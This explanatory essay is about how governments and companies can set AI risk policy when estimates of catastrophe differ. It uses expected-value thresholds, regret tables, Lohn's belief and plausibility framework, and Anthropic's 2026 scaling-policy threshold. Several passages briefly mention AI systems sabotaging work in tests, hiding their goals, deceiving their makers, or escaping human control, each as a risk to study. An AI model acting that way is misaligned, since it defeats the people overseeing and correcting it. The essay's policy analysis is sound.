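Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can know whose odds of catastrophe are right. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government has less freedom to act on such odds than a private person does. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because other people can ignore them. A government that limits what people may do has to justify the limits to those people. If it relies on a forecaster's probability, the forecaster has to justify that number, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no forecaster has a good justification for p(doom).

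Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this matters most when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls mostly on a few people. If a government banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, the people who rely on those models would bear the burden of protection from a danger they may not believe in. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using the same forecasts.

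Defenders reply that doing nothing also rests on an estimate. A government that lets companies build ever more powerful AI has in effect judged the danger small enough to accept. It can't justify that judgement to people who think AI may kill them, and those people haven't agreed to the risk either.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats inaction as neutral, but liberal states usually ask more of people who want to forbid something than of people who want to do it. They make exceptions for activities that endanger bystanders. A council can keep a fireworks factory away from a school without knowing the exact odds of an explosion, because everybody accepts that fireworks explode. Reasonable people still dispute whether AI could escape human control, so public evidence that it can would help the defenders more than a precise probability would.

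The blog post *How do we make uncertainty usable* says it is misguided to dismiss probabilities for being subjective, but proposes looking for numbers that governments would accept under their normal procedures for handling risk. Researchers might find such numbers for parts of the problem, such as how often AI systems sabotage work in tests, although nobody has shown how to find them for the risk of human extinction.

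### When different odds lead to the same choice

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a disaster that would do 100 units of damage. If the chance of disaster is p, the precaution prevents 0.5 × p × 100, or 50p, units of damage on average. It is worth buying if 50p is more than 1, so if p is above 2%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both buy it. If the precaution costs 10 units, the threshold rises to 20%, and only the second person should buy it.

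| Chance of disaster | Average saving | Net gain if the precaution costs 1 | Net gain if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.19 | −0.81 | −9.81 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 0.5 | −8.5 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 1.5 | −7.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 50% | 25 | 24 | 15 |

The costs are invented, but the two lowest probabilities come from the 2022 tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. At these costs, the typical expert would take the cheap precaution and the typical superforecaster wouldn't.

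A buyer only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold, but the threshold depends on several other guesses, including the size of the loss. If the disaster would cause a loss of a million units instead of 100, the cheap precaution is worth buying at any probability above two in a million. Counting everyone who might ever be born can make the loss larger still, until preventing extinction outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God. They add that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe affecting billions of people would seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. A techno-optimist can use a similar calculation to argue the opposite, by counting the people whom AI's cures might save.

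The precaution may also fail. If it has a one in four chance of working at all, the average saving falls to 12.5p and the threshold rises from 2% to 8%, so the person whose estimate is 5% should no longer buy it.

It may even increase the chance of disaster, perhaps by leaving the most powerful AI in the hands of one careless company. If it adds one percentage point, the average loss rises by another unit and the threshold doubles to 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk overall, and Buterin fears that some restrictions would leave most people defenceless. If they are right, no p(doom) is high enough to justify those restrictions, so agreeing on the odds wouldn't end the dispute.

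The calculation also treats society as one person who both pays the cost and gets the benefit. A ban on open models could save society 2.5 units at a cost of 1 unit and still ruin the developers who bear that cost. The government could compensate them in full, and everybody else would still be better off on average. Taxpayers would then be paying for a policy based on disputed odds, but each would pay much less than a developer would have lost.

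People can also agree that a risk is too high without agreeing what to do about it. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". He was explaining why OpenAI wouldn't go public that year, which is a much smaller step than stopping AI development.

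### Paying to find out more

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests a way to show how much evidence lies behind a probability. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. Going by those three, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know only that at least one of the six faces has a star and at most four do. Lohn calls the lower figure, 1/6, the "belief" in a star and the higher one, 4/6, its "plausibility". The gap between them comes from not knowing what is on the other three faces.

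An expert who gives extinction a 25% chance might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. Another might be 0.1% certain that it will, 0.3% certain that it won't, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. The second expert's evidence also favours survival by three to one, so that expert's probability is also 25%. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how likely they think a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence is for and against it.

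A policymaker who gets the second expert's answers has more reason to pay for research first. Suppose a government is considering the precaution that costs 10 units and thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 40% or zero. The average is 20%, which is the threshold, so the government expects to gain nothing by buying the precaution. If a study could first reveal which figure is right, the government would buy the precaution only at 40%, where it expects to gain 50 × 0.40 − 10 = 10 units. The study has an even chance of finding that the figure is 40%, so it is worth up to 5 units.

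A study has to finish before any disaster happens, and it has to examine something observable, such as whether AI systems hide their goals or sabotage their successors. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to respond better to new evidence.

### Choosing a plan that works in many futures

Planners who can't agree on odds can use robust decision-making to look for plans that do tolerably well across many possible futures. They estimate how each of several plans would turn out in each future and look for the conditions in which it fails badly. Then they try to fix the plan and test it again.

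The invented figures below give the total loss from each plan, including what the plan itself costs.

| Plan | AI is easy to control | Danger develops slowly | Danger develops quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Safety tests and emergency plans | 2 | 25 | 70 |
| Halt AI development | 40 | 40 | 50 |

A planner can compare the plans by "regret", the difference between a plan's result and the best result possible in the same future. Doing nothing has a worst regret of 50, in the future where danger develops quickly. A halt has a worst regret of 40, in the future where AI turns out to be easy to control. Safety tests and emergency plans have a worst regret of 20, so a cautious planner would choose them without needing to estimate how likely each future is.

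But the planners still have to decide which futures belong in the table and how bad each would be. If the damage in the last column were ten times as large, the loss there would be 1,000 for doing nothing, 682 for the tests and 140 for the halt, and the halt would have the smallest worst regret. Someone who thinks extinction is about as likely as an alien invasion would want to delete that column. Robust decision-making therefore reduces the need for exact odds, but people still have to judge which dangers are likely enough to consider.

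Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter test. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk from AI is negligible. The precaution costing 1 unit fails this test if it only reduces the chance of an AI disaster, because it would be wasted if there were no such danger. It passes if it also prevents at least 1 unit of ordinary harm, such as computer crime. The test avoids spending on an imaginary danger, but it also rules out low-cost protection that everyone who puts the risk above 2% would want.

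### Deciding with a flawed model

titotal, whose critique found serious faults in the *AI 2027* timeline model, drew a practical lesson from them. People were making life decisions because of the forecast, and titotal advised them to choose plans that would survive extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid any that could "blow up in your face".

One admirer of the critique replied that this advice applies even more to the many people who are doing almost nothing about AI. Extreme uncertainty includes a fair chance of AGI within their lifetimes, and they are acting as if it won't come. He thought that saving less for a few years, putting off having children or leaving university to work on AI safety were reasonable ways to prepare, and that none would be a disaster if AGI came late. This underestimates the risk of putting off children, since some couples who wait will find they can't have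 any. He also conceded that in government a false alarm might do more harm than reacting too slowly.

His better argument was that a robust plan may not exist, or may be poor in every future. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade becoming an expert. Suppose each course achieves 10 units if its timeline is right and nothing if it is wrong, and a compromise achieves 3 either way. The course that suits the likelier timeline will then achieve at least 5 on average, more than the compromise, so even a rough forecast is useful. A group can avoid the problem by dividing the work. If two people take one course each, together they achieve 10 units whichever timeline is right, compared with 6 if both compromise.

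Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that decisions about AI can't wait until forecasting models are as good as those in physics. He said people who reject a flawed model usually act on a made-up number or a vague feeling instead, so the model can be worth using if it is better than those. He agreed that it must also meet some minimum standard, and he thought the model he was defending did. He also wrote that modellers need to justify only the choices that affect the result.

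By that last rule, the *AI 2027* model did badly, because its date depended on a barely justified growth curve. The model was good enough to show that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was worth preparing for, but not to help anyone choose between a plan for 2027 and a plan for 2032. A reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that the uncertainty was also lopsided, since AI could arrive many years later than the scenario's date but hardly more than a year or two earlier. A plan for 2027 therefore also has to be sustainable for much longer.

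### Preparing for the direction of change

Williams is a sceptic, partly because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he finds none of the sceptics' arguments decisive, so he thinks sceptics must accept that the people they doubt might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He also thinks it hugely important that the best of those arguments dispute only the speed and scale of the change expected from AI, not its direction.

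When a policy takes years to prepare, people who agree that dangerous AI is coming may not need to agree on when. Suppose a country needs six years to train inspectors and secure its data centres. If it starts in 2027, it will be ready in 2033. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2029 and a sceptic who expects it in 2035 both have reason to start now. If the sceptic persuades the government to wait until 2031 for clearer evidence, the work won't be finished until 2037, two years after the sceptic's own date. Disagreements of decades still matter, because someone who expects dangerous AI in 2060 can reasonably wait.

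The economist Robin Hanson would usually have governments wait until they see substantial, concrete problems rather than trust abstract analysis of future ones. In *The Urge To Regulate* (2026), he argues that societies end up with far too much regulation because elites gain status by finding problems that justify putting them in charge. In *Society Is Not Software*, Littlejohn, who works at the conservative think tank American Compass, puts the burden of proof on the innovator. After hearing a senior government adviser recommend letting AI spread and then passing laws against specific harms, he replied, following the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, that it is much easier to break things than to put them back together.

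Hanson's account of regulators' motives doesn't show that they are wrong about AI. Waiting works well when the first harms are visible, small enough to survive and quick to correct. Littlejohn's rule suits harms that nobody can reverse, but governments that applied it strictly would block many useful inventions because their makers couldn't prove them safe in advance. Neither rule requires a p(doom), but choosing between them requires judging whether people will be able to undo the damage.

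### Anthropic acts on a forecast

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would have reached without much help from AI, as long as automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. If computing power and better algorithms together brought a ninefold gain in a normal year, a year at double speed would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

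On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

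Anthropic had a good reason to use a forecast. A week earlier it had admitted that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened. Test scores reflect research that has already been done, so a company that waits for them may act months late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

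But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also removed material from METR's report on the company's progress, including its forecasts of future models' results.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It used to promise to halt training at certain thresholds unless it could be sure its AI would be safe, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said there was no sense in making such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt them alone. It now plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, carry out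 ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment systematically. Most of these measures would be useful even if the forecast proved wrong.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on what people do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

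Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy doesn't apply to this delay, because Anthropic chose to bear the cost itself. It would apply to the law Amodei proposes, under which regulators could stop companies from training or releasing a model. A regulator that stopped a company because of a forecast would owe the company and the public an explanation, which it couldn't fully give if the evidence stayed secret.

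### Which policies need precise odds

Some policies depend less than others on precise odds, as Amodei's proposals show. He wants companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to independent tests and give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. These rules could catch security holes and other ordinary faults even if AI never threatens to take over, and they would produce evidence about whether it might. People with very different p(doom)s can support them if compliance is cheap. If only the largest companies can afford to comply, whether the rules are worthwhile depends more on how likely a catastrophe is.

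A regulator's case for blocking a model depends more on evidence about that model than on anyone's p(doom). If testers found that a model helped amateurs make biological weapons, a regulator could justify blocking it without estimating the chance of human extinction. If a model had passed every test, it would be much harder to justify blocking it on the grounds that it might later deceive its makers.

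Amodei also proposes limits on how far AI may speed up AI research, and on the overall pace of AI development. A limit that would be sensible if an intelligence explosion were a year away could hold back useful research for decades if none were coming. The case for a long halt depends even more on the odds, because a halt would delay every benefit of AI and might fail if rival countries carried on. Its supporters need to persuade others that the danger is large and close, and that a halt would reduce it.

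Governments can make a halt possible without deciding to have one. For example, they could develop the technology still needed to check whether the United States and China were keeping to a pause. This would cost far less than stopping AI. People who put the risk at 5% could support the work as insurance, while those who put it at 50% would need the technology for the treaty they want.
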